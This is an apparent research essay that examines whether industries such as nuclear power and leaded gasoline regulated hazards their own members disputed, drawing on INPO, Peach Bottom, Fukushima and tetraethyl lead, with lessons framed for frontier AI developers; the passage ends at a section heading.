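# Self-regulation in industries that disputed their own hazards, and what it suggests for AI developers

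## The question and how industry cases can test it

Industry self-regulation means rules that firms set for themselves collectively, usually through a trade association, without being legally required to. The rules can cover almost any conduct. In *Marking Their Own Homework*, Bowen (2017) mentions schemes on food labelling, privacy, living wages and pollution. She also notes mounting evidence that such schemes too often fail to fix the problem that prompted them. Some have done much better, and since the 1990s academics have published many studies trying to explain why.

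One possible explanation is that firms must agree a danger is real before they can regulate themselves seriously. A firm that thinks its product is harmless has little reason to spend money making it safer, and an industry association whose members disagree about a danger will struggle to write a rule against it.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, disagree about whether their technology could cause mass deaths or a comparable disaster, through misuse or through systems that escape human control. If companies must agree on a hazard before they regulate themselves, these developers will not restrain themselves as a group until they settle that disagreement. The disagreement matters less if older industries controlled hazards that their own members disputed. Nuclear power, leaded gasoline, tobacco, oil and gas, social media and chemicals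 all offer evidence, since firms in these industries admitted some hazards and disputed others for years.

### What counts as serious

Self-regulation is usually defined as rule-making by an industry-level body. Omarova (2011), in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law article on banking, excludes a single company's internal risk controls because a firm deciding for itself faces different incentives from an industry deciding as a group. A safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) therefore does not count as self-regulation when one AI company writes it alone. Omarova also reports a broad consensus that self-regulation needs a government behind it that can enforce the rules or impose its own.

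Self-regulation is substantive when it requires members to give something up, someone other than the member checks compliance, breaches have consequences, and the hazard measurably falls. It is symbolic when members sign up and carry on as before. Many schemes fall in between, and for those it is more useful to identify which conditions are missing than to argue over the label.

The cost requirement excludes standards that firms would want anyway. For example, banks that trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) use standard forms that their trade association drafted. The forms make business cheaper, so a bank has reason to sign one even if it doesn't believe in a hazard.

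Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* ranks trade association codes by how far their checks on companies can be trusted. Under the least trustworthy codes, a company only declares its commitment. Under stronger ones it adopts policies and sets targets, and under the strongest it submits to audits and publishes the results. Even then, an auditor may confirm that a company has a written plan for a chemical spill without finding out whether the plan would work.

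Industry programmes have difficulty punishing members that break their rules. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, the management scholar Andrew King puts a direct way to sanction non-compliant firms first among the conditions for an effective programme. But he adds that competitors who jointly punish another firm may break antitrust law. A member under pressure can also resign. The effective schemes he describes therefore tend to rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

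Measured effect is the hardest part of the test when the feared event is rare. If an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a decade will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. If the yearly chance is twice as high, the figure is still about 82 per cent. Ten safe years are therefore weak evidence that a scheme halved the risk, and investigators have to rely on more frequent events instead, such as leaks, equipment failures and near misses.

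### Knowing, admitting and agreeing

"The industry did not believe it" can mean several things. A firm has private knowledge when its own research finds, or its staff accept, that a product or operation causes harm. Acknowledgment means the firm accepts this in public. Agreement means rival firms hold the same view. A company can know of a danger without admitting it, or admit one that its competitors reject, and an entire industry can agree that there is no danger.

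A disputed hazard is one that some or all firms publicly deny, minimise or call unproven. The dispute may be public denial of private knowledge, in which a firm contests a danger that its own people accept, or sincere disagreement, in which firms reach different conclusions because the evidence leaves room for it. If an industry knew of a danger and denied it, its inaction is evidence that knowledge alone was not enough to make it act, and cannot support the claim that firms fail to act because they lack belief. Forcing a company to open its files can end a denial, while a sincere disagreement needs better evidence or some arrangement that works without it.

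It is not always clear what a company knew. After the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, its former chief executive testified that he did not recall hearing about the transactions that had hidden the extent of its debt. Omarova asks how much of this kind of ignorance among senior bankers was wilful blindness, driven by the wish for short-term profit. A manager who avoids commissioning a study can later say truthfully that the company did not know. People in a large company also hold different opinions, so one worried scientist's memo does not establish what the board believed.

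In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox observe that a firm may adopt a code and fail to change its behaviour through "conscious deception or naivete". The distinction may not matter to people who live near the firm's plant. In either case, according to King and Lenox, the threat of symbolic adoption comes from the inability to verify or enforce compliance.

### Why rivals regulate each other at all

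Firms in one industry often share a reputation, so one firm's accident harms the rest. King and Lenox cite chemical industry polls in which the public did not distinguish between companies, except for people living within a few miles of a plant. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research in which share prices of chemical companies with related operations fell after each accident in the industry, no matter which company was at fault.

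A failure can spread between firms in ways other than reputation. Penn Law Review's *Fateful Bankers* (2011) summarises a reply to Omarova in which the legal scholar David Zaring points out that one bank's insolvency leads to the insolvency of others. Chemical and nuclear companies suffer from each other's failures because the public condemns them together. This gives them a reason to care how a rival runs its plant, but also a reason to care mainly about what the public can see.

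Companies that share a reputation are tempted to free ride, benefiting from others' precautions without taking their own. If nine companies clean up and public opinion of the industry improves, the tenth benefits too. King and Lenox, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argue that very large firms are a partial exception, because a company the size of DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may find precautions worthwhile even if others don't take them. Another problem is adverse selection, in which poor performers tend to join a scheme because membership hides their record. This can happen only while outsiders cannot tell members apart, and a weak code helps prevent them from doing so by making all signatories look alike.

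Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, describe a way to hold firms to shared standards without relying on penalties alone. What they call industrial morality is a set of principles and practices, common to the whole industry, that defines right conduct and publicly commits firms to restraint. In their account, managers come to feel an obligation to one another and to the public, which changes how they see their firm's interests. King and Lenox describe milder pressures that could sustain this, such as embarrassing a laggard at a closed meeting of chief executives. They contrast it with the view of many economists that, without explicit penalties, firms will claim the credit for taking part without doing the work.

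In a passage that Omarova quotes, Gunningham and Rees write that self-regulation probably works best where an industry, or at least its leaders, believe that its prosperity and perhaps its survival depend on self-control. An executive could believe that while thinking the public's fears absurd, so this condition does not require the agreement about danger that the term "industrial morality" seems to imply. But their best examples do not separate fear of the public from fear of the hazard. American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical makers launched Responsible Care, after disasters had turned the public against them. Omarova notes that insiders in both industries were also acutely aware of how much harm their operations could do.

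Another theory doesn't require firms to believe in the hazard. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models firms that restrain themselves to pre-empt law. Citizens who want stricter rules must first pay to organise and lobby. Before they do, firms clean up just enough that the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies that cost. If citizens would value a strict law at 100 and organising would cost them 40, firms can prevent the law by voluntarily supplying a little over 60 of the benefit. The firms need to judge only whether citizens would organise, not whether the pollution is harmful, and they do no more than is needed to prevent the law. Nash's hypothesis that industries adopt voluntary codes only under pressure from public opinion or customers fits this model well.

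### An illustration with invented numbers

Two honest, rational firms can make opposite decisions about the same precaution if they disagree about how much it reduces risk. Suppose the precaution costs 10 and an accident would cost either firm 1,000. Firm A thinks the precaution cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, which is worth 20 to it, so it adopts the precaution. Firm B thinks the cut is only 0.1 points, which is worth 1, so it refuses.

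If refusing also carries a certain penalty of 15, B adopts the precaution even though it still thinks it nearly useless, because it would rather lose 9 (the cost of 10 less the benefit of 1) than 15. If inspectors catch a refusal only half the time, the expected penalty drops to 7.5 and B goes back to refusing. With these figures, inspectors have to catch refusals more than 60 per cent of the time for B to adopt.

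The pressure could also come from A. Suppose an accident at B would cost A 600 through their shared reputation, and A thinks B's precaution would cut the chance of that accident by 2 percentage points. A would then pay up to 12 for B's compliance. B would accept anything above 9, so the two could strike a bargain, or A could spend the money on an inspection scheme instead. If several firms are in A's position, each would prefer that another one paid, so the free-rider problem recurs. Gunningham's study of the chemical industry, the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, gives the classic answer as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on", meaning that the willing majority may have to impose the code on the rest.

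The effect of pressure is less certain. Suppose firms can take a look-alike precaution that costs 2, satisfies the inspector and does nothing for safety. With the penalty of 15 in force, each firm expects the following gains and losses.

| Choice | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Real precaution | 20 − 10 = +10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Look-alike | −2 | −2 |
| Open refusal | −15 | −15 |

Firm B acts only under pressure, so it may do only what is visible to whoever applies that pressure, such as buying a safeguard that merely looks real. Firm A would still install a real one. The quality of checking therefore matters far more for B than for A.

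Believing in the danger may not be enough to make A take the precaution. If the precaution cost 30, A would refuse it too, although its opinion of the danger would not have changed. If an accident would also cost the neighbours 4,000, the same 2-point cut in risk is worth 80 to them, but A includes that amount in its calculation only when a court, an insurer or a regulator makes it do so.

### What would refute the claim

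The opening argument requires only that agreement be necessary for substantive self-regulation, not that it be sufficient. A counterexample would be an industry whose firms disputed a hazard and, during the dispute, adopted a scheme that passed all four parts of the test. A scheme adopted after the firms admitted the hazard would not count, and neither would one required by statute, because obeying a law is not self-regulation. A company that knew of a danger, denied it in public and quietly took expensive precautions would show that public acknowledgment is unnecessary, but it would not show that firms would take such precautions without privately believing in the danger.

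An industry that accepted a danger but took no collective action, or only symbolic action, would be a counterexample to the claim that accepting a danger is sufficient for self-regulation. Drug makers are a possible counterexample. Side effects are well known, and Nash cites a 1998 study that put American deaths from the side effects of drug therapies at more than 100,000 a year. Yet the industry had no plans for a code like the chemical makers', because its members saw no need for one. Two things weaken the case. The law already required drug makers to prove their products safe before sale, and patients feel the benefit of a medicine more directly than anyone feels the benefit of an industrial solvent.

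Two industries are hard to compare because they differ in their customers, their laws, the number and size of their firms and much else, and any of these could explain why one policed itself and the other did not. A better comparison is between two hazards in one industry, one that its companies admit and one that they dispute. The same companies handle both, often with the same trade association and under the same government, and nothing the two cases share can explain a difference in how the companies treat them.

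Disputed hazards probably still differ systematically from admitted ones. Gunningham (1998), in *Environmental Management Systems and Community Participation*, explains that most chemical pollution comes from an identifiable outlet such as a smokestack, or from an accident, so the industry can hardly deny its part and regulators can easily act. Harm that takes decades to appear and is spread over millions of people is easier to dispute, and it is also harder for anyone to press a company about it. Disputed hazards may also cost more to fix. A plant can often prevent leaks and stay in business, whereas the only remedy for a harmful product may be to stop selling it, and a firm may find a danger easier to admit once it has a cheap remedy. If an industry polices the hazard it admits and neglects the one it disputes, then belief, pressure or cost could each explain it. The order of events can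 help to distinguish these explanations, as can cases in which firms changed their position on one hazard or rival firms took different positions on it at the same time.

The historical record is also biased toward dangers that proved real, such as lead and tobacco, because few people write histories of false alarms. A doubt that was reasonable when a company voiced it can look like bad faith fifty years later, so what the company's own researchers had concluded at the time matters more than what everyone knows now.

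## Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

American electricity companies ran commercial reactors for about two decades before they set up a body to police their operation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, gave part of the reason. After many years with no evidence that plants had hurt any member of the public, the belief that they were "sufficiently safe" had become a conviction. The commission thought this explained why nobody had taken several steps that could have prevented the accident.

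Engineers in the nuclear industry had studied what would happen if a huge cooling pipe broke, and had designed automatic equipment to cope with it. They then assumed that a plant able to survive the worst failure needed little analysis of smaller ones. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a series of minor equipment failures confused the operators. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor suffered severe damage. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had warned that operators at another plant had made the same mistake and that it could cause a very serious accident, but no new instructions followed.

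So the same companies prepared thoroughly for the large accident, which they took seriously, and poorly for the other, which they did not. This fits the idea that firms act only on dangers they believe in. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also failed to take the other accident seriously, and its rules pushed companies to prepare for the large one. The companies' preparations may therefore reflect outside pressure as well as their own beliefs.

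The Kemeny Commission wanted the industry to accept that nuclear power is "by its very nature potentially dangerous". It also thought the rules had become so complex that companies were treating compliance as if it were safety. It therefore recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence".

### How INPO works

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) attributes the companies' support to their recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, his book on INPO, from the same idea. He considered INPO a surprising success and credited communal pressure and the "industrial morality" that he and Gunningham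 later described more generally.

INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, but it also lets INPO go straight to the person in charge. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it has 22 member companies, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, many of them on loan from utilities. It expected to borrow another 650 industry employees for short assignments in 2025.

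INPO's main activity is evaluating plants against standards that it writes with the industry's help and sets above the legal minimum. A team visits each plant about every two years. In 2007, a team had 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators and other specialists from rival companies. Teams watch people at work, inspect equipment and observe control-room crews handling simulated emergencies. At the end of the visit, they meet the chief executive, present their findings and rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The company must respond with specific corrections, and the next team checks whether it made them. Since 2014, INPO has also monitored performance data between visits.

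INPO shows the ratings to the companies' chief executives but never to the public. It developed the ratings after a 1983 workshop for chief executives. Rees describes closed meetings at which INPO's president showed the executives how each company's plants had scored. An executive with a bad plant had to face colleagues whose own businesses that plant could harm.

Training has a separate approval system. Since 1985 the industry has run a National Academy for Nuclear Training, and an independent board decides whether to accredit each plant's programmes for operators, maintenance workers and other staff. In 2007 each of the board's panels had five members, and no more than two could come from utilities. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

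INPO can also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities sponsor, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Its members have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with NEIL, and the results affect their premiums. A company that INPO suspended would have trouble getting insurance. Since federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property coverage at each site, suspension could put the company's whole nuclear business at risk. When INPO described the suspension procedure in 2007, it had never suspended a company.

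The industry regulates itself under a federal regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's inspectors read INPO's reports at the plants but do not keep copies. But the separation has not always been complete. In 1982 the NRC reduced one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. INPO must also make sure that the NRC finds out about any breach of federal rules it discovers that a company has not reported.

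INPO's programme is more than symbolic by the definition used here, because members pay for it, lend it their staff and admit inspectors from rival firms. It is less clear whether the programme can impose consequences without the regulator's help.

### Paying for a rival's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives reactor operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Congress passed it to encourage private companies to enter the business despite the threat of enormous claims, and to ensure that victims would be compensated. An operator must pay for harm to the public even if nobody proves it was at fault.

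Each site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident exhausts that sum, the operators of all large reactors must contribute to a common pool, wherever the accident happened. By the NRC's 2024 figures, operators would owe up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5 per cent surcharge would add $0.75 billion, and the original $500 million would bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.6 billion, including the surcharge, for an accident at another company's plant.

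Suppose, for illustration, that each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident big enough to trigger the pool. A company with two reactors would cause such an accident about once in 500 years, and its managers might reasonably expect never to see one. But the other 93 reactors would produce one about every 11 years, and the company would have to help pay each time, whether or not its directors believed a meltdown could happen.

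The incentive has limits. Companies owe the same amount for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so the pool rewards a company more for watching its neighbours than for improving its own plant. The companies' liability also stops at the cap, after which Congress decides whether to provide more. The pool has never had to pay. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of cover. Utilities have probably worried more about damage to their reputation and the new rules that follow an accident.

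### Peach Bottom

In the late 1980s Philadelphia Electric, an INPO member that ran the two working reactors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored what INPO was telling it. INPO normally keeps its dealings with a company private, but Philadelphia Electric's president sent the NRC a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to a member of the company's board on 11 January 1988 (Austin, 1988).

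Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when an INPO team found clear evidence that the plant was getting worse. INPO told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that supervision and accountability were weak. Managers at the plant were reluctant to enforce high standards because they thought headquarters might overrule them. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. At the meeting that followed, the company's executives were so defensive that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter about it. By October 1986 the plant had improved slightly, to a 4.

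The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it criticised management's "defensive attitude", and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. By then Philadelphia Electric had adopted two improvement programmes. It also hired engineers from General Electric to work alongside each shift and make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who complained to management without success and then told the NRC what they had seen. The NRC says it confirmed that operators had sometimes slept on duty, played video games and left the control-room area unattended. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

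Even then, the company's leaders blamed the plant. An advisory panel from other utilities told them in June and again in September that they had failed to accept corporate responsibility. The chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems came from headquarters and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

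In December the company let INPO see records of its internal investigation only after Pate insisted. The records included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. In his letter Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held to account. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners, the leaders of the NRC and every member of its own board.

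Austin forwarded it on 29 January with an assurance that senior management accepted full responsibility. Austin resigned on 3 February, and the chairman and chief executive, James Everett, retired on 13 April, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) told the NRC that its board had elected a new president in March. Public Service Electric and Gas, another part-owner of the plant, had already lent its head of nuclear operations to direct Philadelphia Electric's reactors and the effort to restart them, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988). The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

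INPO had identified the problem early, but 27 months of private warnings did not fix it before the shutdown. Pate's chronology shows that INPO spoke only to the top two executives in that period and did not brief the board until August 1987. NEIL, the insurer, had been entitled to the plant's evaluations since November 1984, but the chronology mentions no action by it before the shutdown. The NRC's private warnings had not worked either. The company changed its position because it lost the use of its reactors. The NRC later fined it $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), but a company spokesman put the total cost of the shutdown at $300 million, or 240 times as much.

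But the executives stayed in office for ten months after the shutdown, and Austin left only after Pate had written to the board and asked for the letter to go to the company's insurer, partners and regulator. Self-regulation seems to have worked here because powerful outsiders learned which people were responsible.

Philadelphia Electric's executives disputed that their own management was making a reactor accident more likely, but nothing in Pate's account suggests that they thought an accident would be harmless. Companies in an industry can agree that a technology is dangerous while each believes that the danger lies elsewhere.

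Peach Bottom may not be typical. When a company corrects its faults after a private warning, there is no public letter, so failed warnings are much easier to find than successful ones.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

By INPO's own figures, American reactors have improved greatly since it was founded. The table combines figures from its 2007 report and its more recent chapter in the NRC's report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, and a scram is an emergency reactor shutdown.

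| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Capacity factor of 63% at a typical plant | Median capacity factor above 91% | Median capability factor, a related measure, above 93% |
| Automatic scrams | Six a year at a typical plant | None in the year at most plants | Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near its lowest ever |

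The NRC's count of significant events (incidents serious enough to raise safety concerns) per reactor also fell by more than 90% between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. INPO now wants to halve the number of consequential events between 2021 and 2030, but admits that this is proving difficult.

Self-regulation is only one possible cause of the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded changes to training, equipment and control rooms. In *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, credits the agency's interventions with restoring a healthy safety culture at several plants, although it suspects that the NRC's own culture was no better than theirs had been. Plants also learned from experience and replaced faulty parts. INPO says, for example, that new steam generators helped. Some poorly performing reactors closed, which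 raised the industry's average performance.

From the late 1990s, many utilities also sold their reactors to specialist companies that earned money only when the plants ran, whereas a traditional utility could usually pass its costs on to customers. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10 per cent increase in operating performance. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not, and found that safety did not get worse after a sale and improved on some measures. But most of the fall in scrams and significant events came before these sales, so new ownership cannot explain all of it.

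The profit motive helps explain why INPO met so little resistance. A typical plant that raised its capacity factor from 63 to 91 per cent would sell 44 per cent more electricity, and every scram it avoided would save it money. Even an executive who thought a meltdown almost impossible therefore had a financial reason to do much of what INPO asked. Precautions against very rare accidents are a harder test of self-regulation, because they cost money and may never bring a visible return.

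In 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed a poor safety culture. Yet in 2007 it reported that no plant had received a 5, its worst rating, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse had not received one in the years before the discovery. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had prevented the damage.

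INPO keeps its ratings secret, so outsiders cannot measure how well they work, for example by checking whether low-rated plants later had more serious incidents or improved faster after a bad rating. Changes in the ratings over time are also hard to interpret, because INPO has raised its standards, and a 2 today may reflect better performance than a 2 in 1990. INPO officials told GAO that if the reports were public, workers would be less candid and utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements. This argument is plausible, since an evaluation depends on people admitting mistakes to visitors from rival firms, although Peach Bottom's managers were defensive even in private.

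INPO's confidentiality keeps safety information from people outside the industry. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry confidentially. In 1988 the governor of Pennsylvania had to order Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and the company appealed. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later recommended INPO as a model for oil companies, and some people now recommend it to AI developers, but the evidence available to them comes largely from INPO itself.

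It is also unclear whether the utilities' belief in the danger made INPO possible. They created it within a year of losing confidence in their plants, but by then they also faced a critical presidential commission and the prospect of much stricter regulation.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japanese utilities used similar reactors, some of the same design as Peach Bottom's, and also belonged to international organisations that arranged peer reviews. From 2005 a national industry body also reviewed their plants. But the utilities treated a severe accident, in which the fuel melts and safety systems cannot contain the damage, as practically impossible in Japan. In 1992 the government's Nuclear Safety Commission said such an accident was so unlikely as to be almost inconceivable from an engineering point of view. It encouraged utilities to prepare for one but did not require them to.

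Critics call this outlook the "safety myth". Utilities and officials had assured host towns that the nuclear plants were safe, and this made later improvements awkward. Adding protection against a meltdown would mean admitting that the plants had not been completely safe before.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami then flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

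The commission found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO had resisted new safety rules, partly through the utilities' trade association, because the rules might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. Regulators often asked the industry what it wanted before they acted. Regulators once told utilities that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, then asked the utilities to write the justification. The trade association used its influence to keep precautions voluntary.

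TEPCO first said that nobody could have foreseen so large a tsunami, but in October 2012 a reform group inside the company concluded that it could have acted beforehand. TEPCO had worried that new measures against severe accidents would alarm local people, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and encourage lawsuits, and that it would have to close its plants until the work was finished. Fear of public opinion, which had helped to create INPO in the United States, gave Japanese utilities a reason to do nothing. In each country the companies shared a reputation, and the Japanese utilities protected theirs by avoiding any sign that they had doubts about safety.

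What TEPCO's leaders privately believed about the tsunami risk is still disputed. In 2008 the company's engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The estimate relied on a government research body's view of where large earthquakes might occur, which some executives considered too speculative. TEPCO asked a civil engineering society to study the matter and built no new defences in the meantime. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this was negligent. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but a higher court overturned the ruling in June 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the disaster. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of them on criminal charges. The executives may have sincerely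 doubted the estimate, but TEPCO's own account of its motives shows that doubt about the science was not the only reason for the delay.

Other Japanese companies reached different decisions about the same hazard. Tohoku Electric built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea after one of its senior engineers insisted on a high site. The plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. At the Tokai plant, further south, the Japan Atomic Power Company was raising the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new local study. The work was nearly complete in March 2011, and the plant kept enough backup power to cool its reactor. These companies protected themselves without waiting for the industry to agree, which suggests that the judgement of individual managers mattered a great deal. But no industry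 body turned their caution into a standard that TEPCO had to meet.

Japanese law also differed in placing no limit on what a utility owed after an accident, and Japan had no shared pool like the one under Price-Anderson. TEPCO therefore had far more to lose from its own accident than an American company would have, and other utilities had less financial reason to ask about its sea defences. The threat of unlimited liability did not make TEPCO act, perhaps because its executives thought the accident would never happen. After 2011 Japan made all nuclear operators contribute to a compensation fund, and in 2012 the industry founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modelled on INPO.

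### Radiation limits and the new reactor companies

American companies today are in a dispute over how much harm small doses of radiation cause. Large doses clearly cause cancer. Regulators assume that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero (the linear no-threshold model). They also require companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. Critics think that very small doses do little or no harm and that the rule wastes money.

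The evidence leaves room for sincere disagreement about the harm from low doses of radiation. Suppose a million people each receive an extra millisievert, the annual limit for public exposure from a licensed plant. A common estimate is that one sievert, a dose a thousand times larger, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The linear model predicts 50 extra deaths, while a model with a threshold predicts none. But around 200,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that figure by about 400 either way, so no study could detect 50 extra deaths.

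The NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which can authorise some test reactors itself, removed ALARA from its own rules.

Established U.S. operators cut their workers' collective radiation dose to about a seventh of its former level during decades in which many radiation specialists, including some of the industry's own, doubted that small doses were harmful. Federal law required companies to keep doses down, and INPO compared their results, so managers had reason to comply whether or not they believed small doses were harmful. The reduction is better evidence that rules can work despite disagreement than that companies would have taken the same precautions voluntarily.

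The companies now designing small reactors also disagree about how much oversight their products need. Some argue that a small reactor contains less radioactive material and produces less heat after shutdown, so even a bad accident would harm few people outside the site. This may be true of some designs, and it differs from the old belief that large plants were safe enough. Kairos Power and NuScale have put their designs through the NRC's reviews. Last Energy instead sued the NRC, together with Texas and Utah, at the end of 2024, arguing that the smallest reactors pose so little danger that they should not need a federal licence. Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, two other start-ups, joined the case in 2025.

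Older operators want lighter regulation too. The industry's lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), has proposed faster licensing and less burdensome inspection, and says that current and future plant operators reviewed its proposals. According to the NRC's *special plenary session transcript 2026* (2026), NEI's president counted more than 370 members, from uranium miners and utilities to new reactor developers and technology companies. Members that disagree about the hazard can still agree that regulation costs too much. However, an operator can ask for quicker inspections without denying that a reactor needs a licence.

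In 2023, INPO set a goal of recruiting the newcomers. It may have less influence over them than it had over the utilities. Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts must contribute to the Price-Anderson pool, and Last Energy's design produces about 20. An operator of a few such units could stay outside the pool and owe nothing for an accident at a large plant, but a serious accident at one of its own reactors could still turn the public against all other reactors.

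## Leaded gasoline in the factory and in the air

The makers of leaded gasoline admitted that its additive, tetraethyl lead, endangered factory workers, because it poisoned them so quickly and violently that nobody could deny it. But they disputed that the lead in car exhaust would slowly harm everyone else, and the question remained in dispute for about fifty years. The same few companies handled both hazards, so comparing the two comes close to testing whether firms control only the dangers they admit.

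### Deaths in the factories

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engines from knocking, a combustion fault that limited their power. The dose cost about a penny. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that Thomas Midgley, who led the work, expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year. Sales began in February 1923. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, which the chemical company DuPont also manufactured.

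Scientists had already questioned the safety of the exhaust. In 1922 the U.S. Surgeon General asked DuPont whether it had considered the effect on the public. Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the matter, under a contract that eventually gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication.

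Manufacturing was dangerous because workers had to open the vessels between stages and breathed concentrated lead vapour. Seven men died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey, between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. Hardly anyone outside the companies noticed. GM hired a young physician, Robert Kehoe, to investigate, and the companies' doctors formed a committee. Yet Standard Oil then opened a plant at Bayway, New Jersey, that used an even more hazardous process. DuPont engineers who visited in September 1924 thought its precautions "grossly inadequate", but Standard ignored the engineers, according to an internal DuPont history quoted in Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (1994).

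In late October five of Bayway's 49 workers died and 35 others fell ill with symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. The plant's chief chemist told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed workers for ignoring instructions. He also washed his hands in what he presented as the pure additive, although he had recently taken a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning. Standard admitted that the concentrated additive was a poison but said the diluted fuel had hurt nobody. New Jersey closed the plant in early November, and New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel.

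Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline on 5 May 1925, after drivers had bought about 300 million gallons. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), the report of the government's committee of experts, gives this date and calls the suspension voluntary. A later federal report says the Surgeon General had suggested it. Rosner and Markowitz instead place the decision at the end of a government conference later in May.

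The companies therefore knew before Bayway opened that the work could kill. This led them to consult doctors, but Standard still built a dangerous plant. The companies stopped production and sales only after the deaths had become front-page news and governments had begun to ban sales.

### The conference and the 1926 report

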